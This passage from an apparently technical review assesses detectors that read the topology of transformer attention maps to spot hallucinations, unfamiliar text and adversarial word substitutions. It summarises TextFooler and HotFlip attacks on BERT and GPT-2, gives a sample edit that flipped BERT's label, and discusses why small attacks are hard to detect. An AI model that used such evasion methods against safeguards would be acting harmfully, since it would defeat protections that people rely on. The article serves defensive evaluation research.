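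A fourth detector comes from the study of graph spectra. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, used the Laplacian of the attention graph, the matrix

L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix recording how much attention each token receives, averaged over the tokens that can see it. The eigenvalues of a Laplacian usually describe how well connected a graph is, and the motivation for the method, LapEigvals, was that hallucinations might come from bottlenecks in the flow of information. The method takes the largest eigenvalues from every head and feeds them to a logistic regression. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored between 0.79 and 0.89 on six sets of questions.

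A causal map has only zeros above its diagonal, though, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries. Each token's eigenvalue is therefore

average attention received − attention to itself

These numbers can't reveal a bottleneck, because they don't depend on how the links fit together.

Results for LapEigvals also vary a lot between studies. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the method scored 0.829 in the original experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. *HalluZig* reran it on the same questions and model and got 0.589, compared with 0.733 for its own method. The 0.24 gap between the two LapEigvals scores is larger than most of the differences between methods. The rerun used a different sampling temperature, and its automatic grader sorted the answers into unequal groups of 711, 91 and 15.

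Averaging a map with its mirror image across the diagonal fills in the zeros, so the eigenvalues depend on the whole graph. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) uses this method to detect faulty tool calls, such as a request to a function that doesn't exist. Its headline result is that a single measure caught 213 of 217 faulty calls by Llama-3.1-8B. The measure's precision was 23.6%, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls in the test. Its AUROC was 0.541, barely above chance. Combinations of five measures did much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on Mistral-7B, but they use the model's hidden activations as well as its attention.

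### Simple sink scores against topology

If these detectors mostly measure sinks, measuring sinks directly should work about as well. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested this with a detector called SinkProbe. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. SinkProbe passes the highest few scores from each head, without their token positions, to a logistic regression.

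In LapEigvals, a token's eigenvalue is exactly its sink score minus its self-attention. In the four-token map, the sink scores are 0.85, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the eigenvalues are −0.15, 0, 0 and 0. The first token's self-attention in a causal map is always 1, so its eigenvalue cannot exceed zero. LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it will tend to discard the first token, which is usually the strongest sink. SinkProbe keeps the first token, which may partly explain why it scores higher.

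The evidence linking sinks to TOHA is weaker. Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks are likely to enter TOHA's spanning tree because they lie close to so many tokens, but they don't measure how often this happens. In the four-token map, suppose tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 are the answer. The answer tokens attach to the prompt at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.25, so the answer appears to be firmly based on the prompt. But both attach through token 1, the sink, and give only 0.1 of their attention to token 2, the only prompt token with any content.

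SinkProbe was compared directly with a topological method on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions and maths problems. The topological method computed TOHA's prompt-to-answer distance for the attention heads and fed it to the same kind of logistic regression as SinkProbe, so it differs slightly from the TOHA that Bazarova and colleagues published. SinkProbe scored higher than this method in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and highest of all seven methods tested in 23.

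| AUROC | Topological distance | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, Mistral-Nemo | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| HaluEval questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.879 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-3.5 | 0.797 | 0.761 |

Simple sink scores beat the topological method, but usually by only about 0.01, which is no more than the typical variation between test splits. The 28 combinations also aren't independent, because they share models and questions. It is safer to conclude that building a spanning tree gave no advantage over averaging the columns of the attention map. The best evidence that topology helps comes from CodeTD, where the topological numbers usually added a little to the self-attention averages. Neither study tested the other's detector. Self-attention is also partly a measure of sinks, because attention to a sink reduces what a token has left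 for itself.

The strongest sinks were mostly the start-of-text marker, spaces, punctuation and markers of answer format, and rarely words with meaning. Features that depend on them may therefore change when a text's formatting changes, even if its content stays the same.

Attention maps also don't show how much each token contributes to a head's output. A head multiplies each attention weight by the value vector of the token it points to. Many sinks have value vectors close to zero, so a token can receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing. SinkProbe's classifier seemed to rely more on sinks with large value vectors, which do contribute. A persistence diagram doesn't distinguish between the two types of sink, so it can change a lot when the model's computation barely changes, and vice versa.

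### The length of the text

Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so the average weight falls as the text gets longer. If every token attends equally to all n tokens, every weight is 1/n and every distance is 1 − 1/n. All the components then merge at 0.90 in a text of 10 tokens and at 0.98 in a text of 50. Attention is uniform in both texts, but a detector trained on short texts would receive values unlike those in its training data when given the longer one.

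In a causal map with equal attention, token i gives 1/i of its attention to each token it can see, so it joins the graph at 1 − 1/i. The average bar again grows with length.

| Tokens | Every bar, two-way map | Sum of bars, two-way map | Average bar, causal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 48.0 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 498.0 | 0.99 |

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes most, but not all, of the growth. Voronkova and colleagues divide this way and conclude that their features have no spurious correlation with program length, but the last column shows that an average can still depend on length. A strong sink weakens the effect. If every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink, the average bar is 0.2 however long the text is. Length therefore matters most in heads that spread their attention widely.

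*HalluZig* has the same problem for a different reason. It keeps a fixed share of the links in each layer, so the length of the text determines the number of links. By the formula for loops in a graph without triangles, a layer's loop count then depends only on the text's length and the number of components, and it will differ a great deal between texts of different lengths. The method can still learn from which loops survive into the next layer.

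Kushnareva and colleagues' probing analysis shows that real features carry information about length, since sentence length was one of the few properties a classifier could recover from them. How much this inflates a detector's score depends on the test set. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) measured how well length alone detects hallucinations on three benchmarks where the answers come with the dataset. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on a medical set and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval, short answers are almost always true and long ones almost always false, so a detector could do very well by counting tokens.

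To correct for length, Dahlem and colleagues then sorted the answers into groups of similar length, removed any remaining linear trend within each group, computed the AUROC inside the groups and averaged the results. This lowered some scores by as much as 0.28, but their strongest attention measures still scored between 0.62 and 0.84. These measures are spectral, but like persistence diagrams they start from attention weights that shrink as the text grows. Length was a much weaker shortcut in the CodeTD experiments, where program length alone scored between 0.52 and 0.62, well below the detector.

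Swapping one word for another barely changes a text's length, but text from a new source or a prompt with extra instructions often differs in length from ordinary inputs. A high detection score on such inputs is weak evidence that the topological features respond to anything besides length, unless the researchers matched the lengths or reported how well length alone detects them.

### The loss of direction

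Keeping only the larger of each pair's two weights discards the direction of attention. In the four-token example of the previous section, attention runs around a ring from a to b to c to d and back to a. A map in which it runs the other way, with a weight of 0.7 from b to a, 0.6 from c to b and so on, can have the same diagram.

Dahlem and colleagues proved that a large family of spectral measures has the same blind spot. They first rescale the attention map to even out how much attention different tokens receive. Call the result M, and let Mᵀ be its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped, in which every link points the opposite way. The theorem covers any measure that depends only on

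- the singular values of M, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, or
- the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2.

Every such measure gives M and Mᵀ the same score, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, and swapping M with Mᵀ doesn't change the average of the two matrices. For example, with two tokens, a map in which only the second attends to the first and a map in which only the first attends to the second both have singular values of 1 and 0.

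This theorem doesn't cover TOHA, as Dahlem and colleagues note, because a spanning tree between prompt and answer isn't a spectral measure. But TOHA's links have a strength and no direction, so reversing all of them would leave its score unchanged too. TOHA does label each token as prompt or answer. In a causal model the answer comes after the prompt, so every link between the two must run from an answer token back to a prompt token, and their direction is known in advance.

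Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the blind methods, but the theorem does not seem to apply to its published formula. The formula uses the attention each token *receives*, and swapping rows and columns changes that attention. For the map with the sink, the swap would change the eigenvalues from −0.15, 0, 0 and 0 to 0, 0.4, 0.23 and 0.15.

In a causal model, one of the two attention weights between any pair of tokens is zero, so keeping only the larger discards no weights. It does hide which token came later, but this can sometimes be partly inferred, because the attention a token gives sums to 1, while the attention it receives has no such limit. A token with three links stronger than 0.5 must therefore receive attention through at least two of them.

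The experiments also suggest that direction adds little, at least for hallucination detection. Dahlem and colleagues computed how far each map is from being symmetric, which measures the amount of one-way attention but not its direction. On HaluEval, this measure scored only 0.54 to 0.65 for five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiments on smaller models, adding it to the other measures raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012. Perez and Reinauer's Directed construction brought no clear gain either. Ignoring direction can lose more information in two-way models such as BERT, because both weights of a pair can be large and the usual rule gives (0.7, 0.1) the same distance as (0.7, 0.7).

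### How far a small change can move the diagram

Voronkova and colleagues count stability among the main advantages of persistence diagrams. Stability here means that if no attention weight in a head changes by more than ε, no dot in that head's diagram moves by more than ε in either coordinate, though features with a lifetime of up to 2ε may appear or vanish. This result applies only to maps of the same size, so it doesn't cover edits that add or remove tokens.

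Voronkova and colleagues suggest that spectral methods lack this guarantee, and eigenvalue methods can be less stable in general. But on a causal map, each LapEigvals number is an average of weights minus a single weight, so it can't change by more than 2ε either.

Stability helps a detector ignore harmless rewording, but it also helps an attacker, because an edit that changes every attention weight only slightly can change each bar only slightly. The detector's best chance of detecting such an edit is to add up the small changes. If no weight in a 50-token text changes by more than 0.02, no component bar can change by more than 0.02, but the sum of the 49 bars can change by up to 0.98. A classifier that uses all 144 of BERT's heads can combine many such sums, which helps provided that an attack shifts them in a consistent direction.

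## Do adversarial word changes show up in the topology?

The first evidence that attacks shift topological features in a consistent direction came from image recognition, several years before anyone measured the topology of attention maps.

### The precedent in image models

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) trained a simple network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. They then made nine versions of each of 50 images, each altered so that the network mistook it for a different wrong digit, which gave 450 adversarial images. For each image, they drew a graph of the network's neurons, weighted each link by the strength of the signal passing along it, and kept the strongest 1% of links in each layer.

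Their best detector used persistent homology to find the long-lived components of this graph and counted the links inside them. Adversarial images tended to have more of these links. On 450 adversarial and 450 clean images, the detector was 96.9% accurate. Accuracy was 98.4% on a second set of attacks, which altered the images more and made the network more confident in its wrong answers. The detector missed none of these attacks and raised 14 false alarms.

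These are the best results from several settings, and the setting mattered a great deal. When Gebhart and Schrater halved the minimum lifetime for a component to count as long-lived, accuracy on the first set fell to 81.6% and the detector missed 158 of the 450 attacks. They also doubted that the computation would be practical for larger image collections.

Later researchers mostly applied the idea to a model's internal vectors. In a student thesis, *Neural Network Adversarial Perturbation Analysis and Detection*, Liu trained a classifier on persistence images of a network's activations. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (2025) finds that, in models that match images with text, topological measures change steadily as a dataset includes more adversarial samples. This helps detect whether a set of inputs contains attacks, which is easier than judging a single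 input.

### The film reviews that fooled BERT

For their attack test, Perez and Reinauer trained BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review passages labelled positive or negative. They then altered 100 passages with TextAttack, a program that automates published attacks, and kept the 89 edits that made BERT mislabel a passage it had labelled correctly. One edit turned "It's a charming and often affecting journey" into "It 's a cutie and often afflicts journey", which changed BERT's answer from positive to negative.

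The topological classifier learned the same task from persistence images of this BERT's attention maps, without seeing the words. Its answer stayed the same on 46 of the 89 edits, or 52%. Perez and Reinauer repeated the test with fewer attention heads, from 70 down to one, and the number ranged from 39 to 52 with no clear trend. With only 89 edits, chance could move the percentage by about ten points either way, so these differences mean little.

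Six of the 46 unchanged answers were wrong before and after the edit. The classifier was right on 83 passages before the edit and stayed right on 40 of them (48%).

Perez and Reinauer conclude that the topological model is much more stable than BERT, but the comparison is unfair. BERT scores zero because the test contains only edits that fooled it. The attack checks BERT's answer after each change and stops once the answer flips, which often leaves the text only just on the wrong side of BERT's boundary between positive and negative. Any other classifier has a somewhat different boundary, so some of the edits won't fool it. A second BERT trained from a different random start might also have kept its answer on many of the 89. Perez and Reinauer didn't try one, nor did they attack the topological classifier and test BERT on the resulting edits.

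The topological classifier uses attention maps from the same BERT that the edits fooled, so in nearly half of the cases the maps still contained enough information to recover the right label.

### From robustness to detection

Keeping the right label is robustness, not detection. The simplest way to get an alarm from this experiment would be to flag any text on which BERT and the topological classifier disagree, and the published counts show how well that would work:

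| | BERT | Topological classifier | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 original passages | right on 89 | right on 83 | 6 |
| 89 edited passages | right on 0 | right on 40 | 40 |

The alarm would catch 45% of the attacks and wrongly flag 7% of the originals. On this even mix of attacks and originals, it would be right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adversarial word changes do alter the topology, so a better detector might look for traces of the attack there. For the first ten attacks, Perez and Reinauer measured the distance between each head's persistence images for the original and the edited text. The size of the change depended heavily on the attack. In the first head of the first layer, for example, it varied by up to a factor of 100. A threshold low enough to catch the smallest changes would probably also flag a lot of harmless variation.

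Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Topological Data Analysis to Characterize the Layers of Language Models*, examined these changes in BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They trained the models to judge IMDb film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, which looks for replacements among the 50 words closest in meaning to the original. As Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) explain in *BERT is Robust!*, TextFooler accepts a replacement only if measures of word and sentence similarity stay above fixed limits. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports successful attacks on IMDb reviews that changed ten words or fewer, though the average review has 215.

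Tang and colleagues compared topological features before and after each attack using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one persistence diagram into another. They found statistically significant changes across layers in all three models, with the largest in the late layers. The topological distances also separated the layers more clearly than a simple baseline that summed the changes in attention weights.

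Adversarial word changes do show up in the topology of attention maps, but both experiments measure the distance between an edited text and its original. A detector in use never has the original, so it has to classify a single text as normal or abnormal from its topology alone. A shift that is obvious next to the original may be tiny compared with the ordinary differences between two unedited reviews, especially since the features also vary with text length and attention sinks.

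### Attacks, edits and bad grammar

Any edit will change the attention maps somewhat, so a detector also needs to distinguish attacks from harmless edits. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared an attack on GPT-2 with random token replacements in the same positions. The attack was based on HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that raise its prediction error as much as possible. These tokens disrupted GPT-2's output and hidden states more than the random ones did, so editing alone does not explain the attack's effect.

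It is less clear that a synonym attack would. HotFlip is free to choose words that make no sense in context, while TextFooler has to choose similar ones. In the same study, ordinary synonyms disturbed GPT-2 less than other kinds of edit. Its average prediction error per token was 3.92 on clean text, and the changes below raised it as follows:

| Change | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 5% of words replaced with synonyms | 4.21 |
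| 5% of words replaced with random words | 4.67 |
| Keyboard typos in 5% of characters | 5.91 |

The typos affect more of the text than the other two changes, since a 5% error rate per character changes roughly one word in five. If the topology of attention follows the same pattern, which Chan and colleagues didn't measure, a detector sensitive enough to catch a few adversarial synonyms would also flag many ordinary texts that contain typos.

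Poor-quality attacks can make detection look too easy. Perez and Reinauer note that their edited reviews are mostly not correct or understandable. A typical phrase is "often afflicts journey". Such results seem to be common. *Breaking BERT* (2025) reports that Hauser and colleagues examined four word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, and found that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve the meaning of the text.

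Attention topology picks up grammatical errors about as well as BERT does. Perez and Reinauer left CoLA, the grammar test, out of their attack experiments because the edits tended to make correct sentences ungrammatical, so BERT's new answer was right even though TextAttack counted it as a success. A detector trained on such clumsy edits could therefore learn to detect broken English instead of attacks. It would then miss fluent edits and flag text written by people who are still learning English.

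Perez and Reinauer end by suggesting that someone train a classifier specifically to detect attacks from the topology of attention graphs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one for adversarial word changes. It wouldn't be hard to build, since the logistic regression that Kushnareva and colleagues trained to recognise machine-written text could be retrained on reviews with and without adversarial edits. A convincing test would need harmless synonym swaps and typos among the clean examples, and attacks of a kind the detector had not seen in training.

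### A topological score for whole datasets

Chauhan and Kaul (2022), in *BERTops*, also connected topology with attacks on BERT, but they used hidden states instead of attention maps. They ran a dataset's training texts through BERT and took the final summary vector of each. A text is therefore one point in space, and all the texts with the same label form a cloud of points. Persistent homology measures how spread out the cloud is, and Chauhan and Kaul reduce its diagram to one number:

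score = (1/N) Σ ((dᵢ − bᵢ) / D)ᵖ × ((dᵢ + bᵢ) / 2D)^q

Here bᵢ and dᵢ are the birth and death of feature i, N is the number of features and D is the largest death value. The first factor gives more weight to features with long lifetimes, and the second gives more weight to features that exist at large distances. For example, with D = 1 and both exponents equal to 2, a component that lasts from 0 to 0.5 contributes 0.016 to the sum. A loop that lasts from 0.5 to 1 has the same lifetime but contributes 0.14, nine times as much. Chauhan and Kaul average the score over exponents of 2 and 3, and then over the labels.

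A high topological score means that texts with the same label are widely scattered. Chauhan and Kaul expected this to put more texts near the boundary between labels, where a small edit can change BERT's answer. To test this, they attacked 1,000 texts from each of ten datasets with six methods. The rank correlation between the score and the attacks' success rate was 0.55 for TextFooler and ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across the six attacks (1 would mean that the score ranks the datasets perfectly). The score did better than two simpler measures of spread on four of the six attacks.

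With ten datasets, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the highest of the six does. The score also describes a dataset and the model trained on it. A developer could use it to predict whether a model is likely to be easy to attack, without the hours of computing a trial attack can take, but not to determine whether a particular text is an attack.

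### What a topological detector would have to beat

Other methods already detect adversarial text fairly well. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the same idea about boundaries. If an attacked text sits in an unstable region near a boundary, hiding one of its words should move the model's internal representation further than hiding a word in a normal text would.

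GPS first ranks the words by their importance to the model's answer, using gradients, which measure how strongly the answer depends on each word. It then hides the top 20 words one at a time and records how far the average of the final hidden states moves. A small neural network takes the importance and movement of each word in order and classifies the text as attacked or clean. In Tuck and Verma's example, an attacker changes "awful" to "terrible" in a film review. Hiding "terrible" moves the representation by 0.028, while hiding "awful" in the original moves it by 0.014. Across all their experiments, attacked texts were about 1.9 times as sensitive as clean ones.

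They tested GPS on news articles, IMDb reviews and Yelp reviews, with RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa as the target models. Of the three attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters. BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose the replacements. Each test set had 1,000 texts, and random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model. It also includes two other detectors: TextShield, which combines several gradient measures, and a method that measures how sharply the model's error rises around a text.

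| Accuracy (%) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words ranked by gradients | 89 | 83 | 93 |
| GPS, words ranked by attention | 79 | 73 | 85 |
| GPS, words chosen at random | 78 | 71 | 83 |
| TextShield | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| Sharpness of the error | 87 | 85 | 85 |

A topological detector would therefore need to be about 85% to 90% accurate on word-level attacks to be competitive. The disagreement alarm computed from Perez and Reinauer's counts is 69% accurate, though on much shorter texts and with a classifier they did not intend as a detector.

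The second row of the table shows that ranking words by attention located the edited words barely better than choosing at random, which is a bad sign for attention-based methods. But the ranking averages all the heads in each layer, and a topological detector can analyze each head separately. It also doesn't need to find the edited words if the overall pattern of links reveals the attack.

GPS has weaknesses that another detector might avoid. It needs labelled attacks for training, access to the model's gradients, and an extra run of the model for each word it hides, although hiding five words gave about 98% of the performance of hiding fifty. It usually transferred well to new datasets and models, but a version trained on DeepWordBug's character changes dropped from an F1 score of 0.94 to 0.65 when tested on BERT-Attack. Its accuracy is also too low for settings where attacks are rare. If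 its 11% error rate on TextFooler applied equally to attacks and clean texts, and one text in a thousand were an attack, GPS would raise about 120 false alarms for each attack it caught.

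## Can the topology reveal text from outside the training distribution?

Pollano and colleagues tested their topological detector on text from three sources outside the training distribution. It detected text from one source well but did little better than chance on the other two.

### Far, near and same-domain shifts

A text can be unfamiliar in its subject or in its style. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, separate semantic features, which help decide what label a text should get, from background features such as style, which are the same whatever the label. Pollano and colleagues drew on this work to choose their tests. Their familiar data were headlines and summaries of politics and entertainment articles from the news site HuffPost, and they compared these with three other sources:

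- **Far shift:** film reviews from IMDb, which come from a different domain.
- **Near shift:** summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which come from a different source with similar content.
- **Same-domain shift:** business articles from HuffPost, which differ only in topic.

The detector scores a text by how far its topological features are from those of in-distribution texts, using either the nearest-neighbour or the Mahalanobis distance. A comparison detector applies the same two distances to BERT-base's CLS embedding, a vector that summarises the text. Pollano and colleagues tested both detectors on the original pretrained BERT and again after fine-tuning it on 30,000 articles to distinguish politics from entertainment.

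The table gives the AUROC for the nearest-neighbour distance first and the Mahalanobis distance second.

| Foreign texts | Topology, original BERT | CLS, original BERT | Topology, fine-tuned | CLS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews (far) | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (near) | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| HuffPost business (same domain) | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.88 / 0.89 |

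With the threshold set to accept 95% of texts from the training distribution, the topological detector wrongly accepted 8% to 12% of the film reviews, while the CLS detector accepted 70% to 92%. On the other two sources, the topological detector accepted 89% to 93% of the texts from outside the training distribution. A detector that ignored its input would accept 95%, so the topological detector did little better than chance on these sources.

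### What each detector missed

Pollano and colleagues then looked at individual texts. The film reviews with the most extreme topological scores had odd layouts. One was a string of fragments joined by long runs of dots, and another was a list of the viewer's reactions ("Laugh", "Smirk", "Yawn") separated by asterisks. The CNN/Daily Mail items that looked most familiar were written like ordinary HuffPost items, even when their subjects were unrelated. For example, the nearest familiar text to a report of a dust storm in Belarus was about cuts to American food aid.

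The CLS detector made the opposite mistake. It matched a film review asking for more DVD releases with a HuffPost column about new DVDs, and a review praising an actress with an article about the film *Erin Brockovich*. These few examples were hand-picked, but they fit the earlier probing results, in which topological features carried information about a sentence's structure but little about its meaning.

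How "far" a text is from the familiar data depends on what a detector measures. IMDb reviews are far from HuffPost articles in style but fairly close in subject, because some of the familiar articles were entertainment news. This overlap made the IMDb test unusually hard for the CLS detector, which might have scored a good deal higher if the familiar articles had all been about politics.

Fine-tuning raised or lowered the topological detector's AUROC by at most 0.04. Pollano and colleagues suggest that learning to separate politics from entertainment changes how BERT represents meaning but has little effect on the structure that topology measures. The same training raised the CLS detector's AUROC on business news by 0.25 to 0.30. On film reviews, it raised that detector's AUROC slightly, but it also raised the share of reviews wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold, from 88% to 92% with one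 distance measure and from 70% to 85% with the other.

Since the two detectors fail on different texts, Pollano and colleagues propose combining them, though they didn't test a combination.

### Does length explain the result on film reviews?

IMDb reviews average about 215 words, while the four HuffPost items that Pollano and colleagues quote have about 30 each. The researchers report neither average lengths nor a control for length, and they list similar length as one reason the CNN/Daily Mail items were hard to detect.

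Several of their features depend directly on the number of tokens. For example, they list the features of one head for the headline "President issues vows as tensions with China rise", which has ten tokens including BERT's two special ones. The component entropy is 3.108 bits. Ten tokens give nine finite bars, whose highest possible entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the feature is at 98% of its maximum. That maximum depends only on length, and would be 7.6 bits for a text of 200 tokens.

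A strong attention sink doesn't remove this effect. It can keep the average bar the same however long the text is, but if every token gives the sink about the same share of its attention, the bars are nearly equal. The entropy is then close to its maximum, which depends only on the number of tokens.

The features for voids and for their four-dimensional counterparts (H3) may also depend on text length. When a diagram is empty, the software sets its entropy to −1, as it did in both dimensions for the example headline. A single void raises the value to 0. If only 1% of familiar texts have a void in a given head, then after rescaling, a text with a void is about ten standard deviations from a text without one. Longer texts have more chances to form a void, so film reviews could look very unusual on these features just because they are longer.

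Pollano and colleagues don't mention shortening the reviews, but they may have done so because computing H3 can involve groups of five tokens, and a 200-token text contains 2.5 billion such groups. Shortening would remove the difference in length only if the limit were below the length of a typical news item.

The two oddly punctuated reviews are inconclusive because they are unusual in structure and also longer than their word counts suggest. BERT usually turns each punctuation mark into a separate token, so a run of 20 dots adds 20 tokens.

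Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how matching the lengths of texts changes the scores of detectors that don't use topology. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small causal model, and one task was to detect spam among ordinary text messages. To match lengths, Saghir sorted the messages into groups of similar length and took equal numbers of spam and normal messages from each group. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, a second's fell from 0.890 to 0.828, and a third's rose from 0.828 to 0.848.

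A difference in text length therefore doesn't prove that a detector relies on length. But in Pollano and colleagues' experiment, many of the features grow with length almost by definition, and the only source that was easy to detect also had much longer texts than the others. Length probably explains much of the 0.94 to 0.96 scores, and we can't tell from the published results how much would remain without it.

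### Information that a distance score can miss

The low scores on CNN/Daily Mail may understate how much information the topological features contain. When Pollano and colleagues projected the features onto a plane, the CNN/Daily Mail texts formed a cluster, but it was too close to the in-distribution texts for either distance measure to separate them.

Saghir found a more extreme version of this problem. On a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644. A Mahalanobis-type distance using the same nine features scored 0.444, so it ranked the hateful tweets as slightly more normal than the ordinary ones. The average squared distance of a group from the familiar centre is

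average squared distance = (distance of the group's own centre)² + spread around that centre

If familiar texts have a centre at 0 and a variance of 1, their average squared distance from that centre is 1. Foreign texts with a centre at 0.6 and a variance of 0.25 average only 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so most of them would look more familiar than the familiar texts do, even though their centre is further away. When Saghir gave both groups of tweets the same spread, the distance score rose to 0.545, still below the labelled classifier.

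A classifier trained on labelled HuffPost and CNN/Daily Mail texts might therefore separate them by topology much better than a distance does. But it would need examples from the out-of-distribution source in advance, which Pollano and colleagues ruled out.

### How strong a rival is the CLS embedding?

The CLS embedding of the original BERT is a weak baseline. BERT's creators warned that without fine-tuning it isn't a meaningful representation of a sentence. Pollano and colleagues mention the warning, but justify using the embedding partly by citing Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), who found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that the equivalent vector was a near-perfect detector in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more varied text.

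Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a topic classification collection, as their familiar data. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vector detected IMDb reviews with an AUROC of 0.988 or 0.990, depending on the distance measure, and wrongly accepted under 2% of them. The best topological result on IMDb reviews was an AUROC of 0.958, with 8% wrongly accepted. RoBERTa also separated 20 Newsgroups perfectly from the HuffPost collection.

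The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because 20 Newsgroups may be further from film reviews in subject than HuffPost's entertainment pages are. Uppaal and colleagues also didn't match text lengths, so differences in length may have raised their scores. Still, BERT's scores of 0.68 to 0.81 don't show that summary vectors in general are bad at detecting film reviews. Testing that would require running RoBERTa on the same HuffPost and IMDb texts.

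Uppaal and colleagues got results similar to those of Pollano and colleagues on a same-domain shift. They divided the HuffPost collection into familiar and unfamiliar topics. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance. Standard fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.925 and 0.877, but on IMDb reviews it lowered the nearest-neighbour score from 0.988 to 0.951. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the original model puts all texts from one source in a single cluster, so texts from other sources stand out. Fine-tuning splits that cluster by topic, which makes new topics easier to detect, but texts from other sources can end up in the gaps between clusters.

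The comparison also favors the topological detector because the detector uses attention maps from all 12 layers of BERT, while the CLS embedding comes only from the last. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that the last layer is rarely the best for this task and that choosing the best layer gives far better results. A stronger baseline would combine the CLS embeddings from every layer.

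### Estimating whether a prediction is wrong

Unfamiliar text matters mostly because the model may get it wrong, so a detector could predict errors directly. This overlaps only partly with detecting unfamiliar text, since a model can make mistakes on familiar text and can also handle unfamiliar text correctly. Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, used attention topology to estimate how likely BERT's answer is to be correct.

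They fine-tuned BERT models to judge grammar in English, Italian and Russian, and to distinguish human text from GPT-2 output. They call this last task adversarial text detection, but the GPT-2 texts are ordinary output and not attacks. They then kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small neural network to turn topological features into a confidence s between 0 and 1.

No dataset contains the correct confidence for each answer, so the network learns it indirectly. During training, it can replace part of BERT's prediction with the true answer, at a price:

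p′ = s·p + (1 − s)·y

loss = −Σ y log p′ − λ log s

Here p is the probability BERT gives to each answer, y is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the other, and λ sets the penalty for low confidence. Suppose λ is 0.1 and BERT gives the true answer a probability of only 0.2. The loss is 1.61 at full confidence, while a confidence of 0.5 raises p′ to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 0.58. If BERT gives the true answer 0.95, the loss is 0.05 at full confidence and 0.09 at a confidence of 0.5. The network therefore minimizes its loss by being confident only when BERT is right.

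Kushnareva and colleagues used most of the same features, which are computed separately for each head. Kostenok and colleagues added a second type that compares two heads on the same text. They build a graph from the smaller of the two heads' weights for each pair of tokens, then measure how one head's components and loops differ from those of that graph. The difference is zero when the two heads are identical.

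Each method's score comes from removing the least confident answers step by step and measuring BERT's accuracy on the rest. The table shows the area between the resulting accuracy curve and BERT's accuracy on the full test set. Higher scores are better, and random removal would give about zero.

| | English | Italian | Russian | GPT-2 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
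| Mahalanobis distance on hidden states | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Same small network on hidden states | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Topology, single heads | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| Topology, with pairs of heads | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

Topological features did better than hidden states when both went through the same kind of network, a fairer comparison than most in this field. However, features from single heads only matched the Mahalanobis distance, and it was features from pairs of heads that clearly beat it.

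That lead may be partly luck. On the English data, most of the pairs Kostenok and colleagues tried changed the score by 0.002 or less from the single-head result of 0.087, while the best raised it to 0.096. They kept up to five of the best pairs and don't describe separate data for choosing them. The English test set has 527 sentences, of which BERT got about 79 wrong, so a few errors could account for much of the gain.

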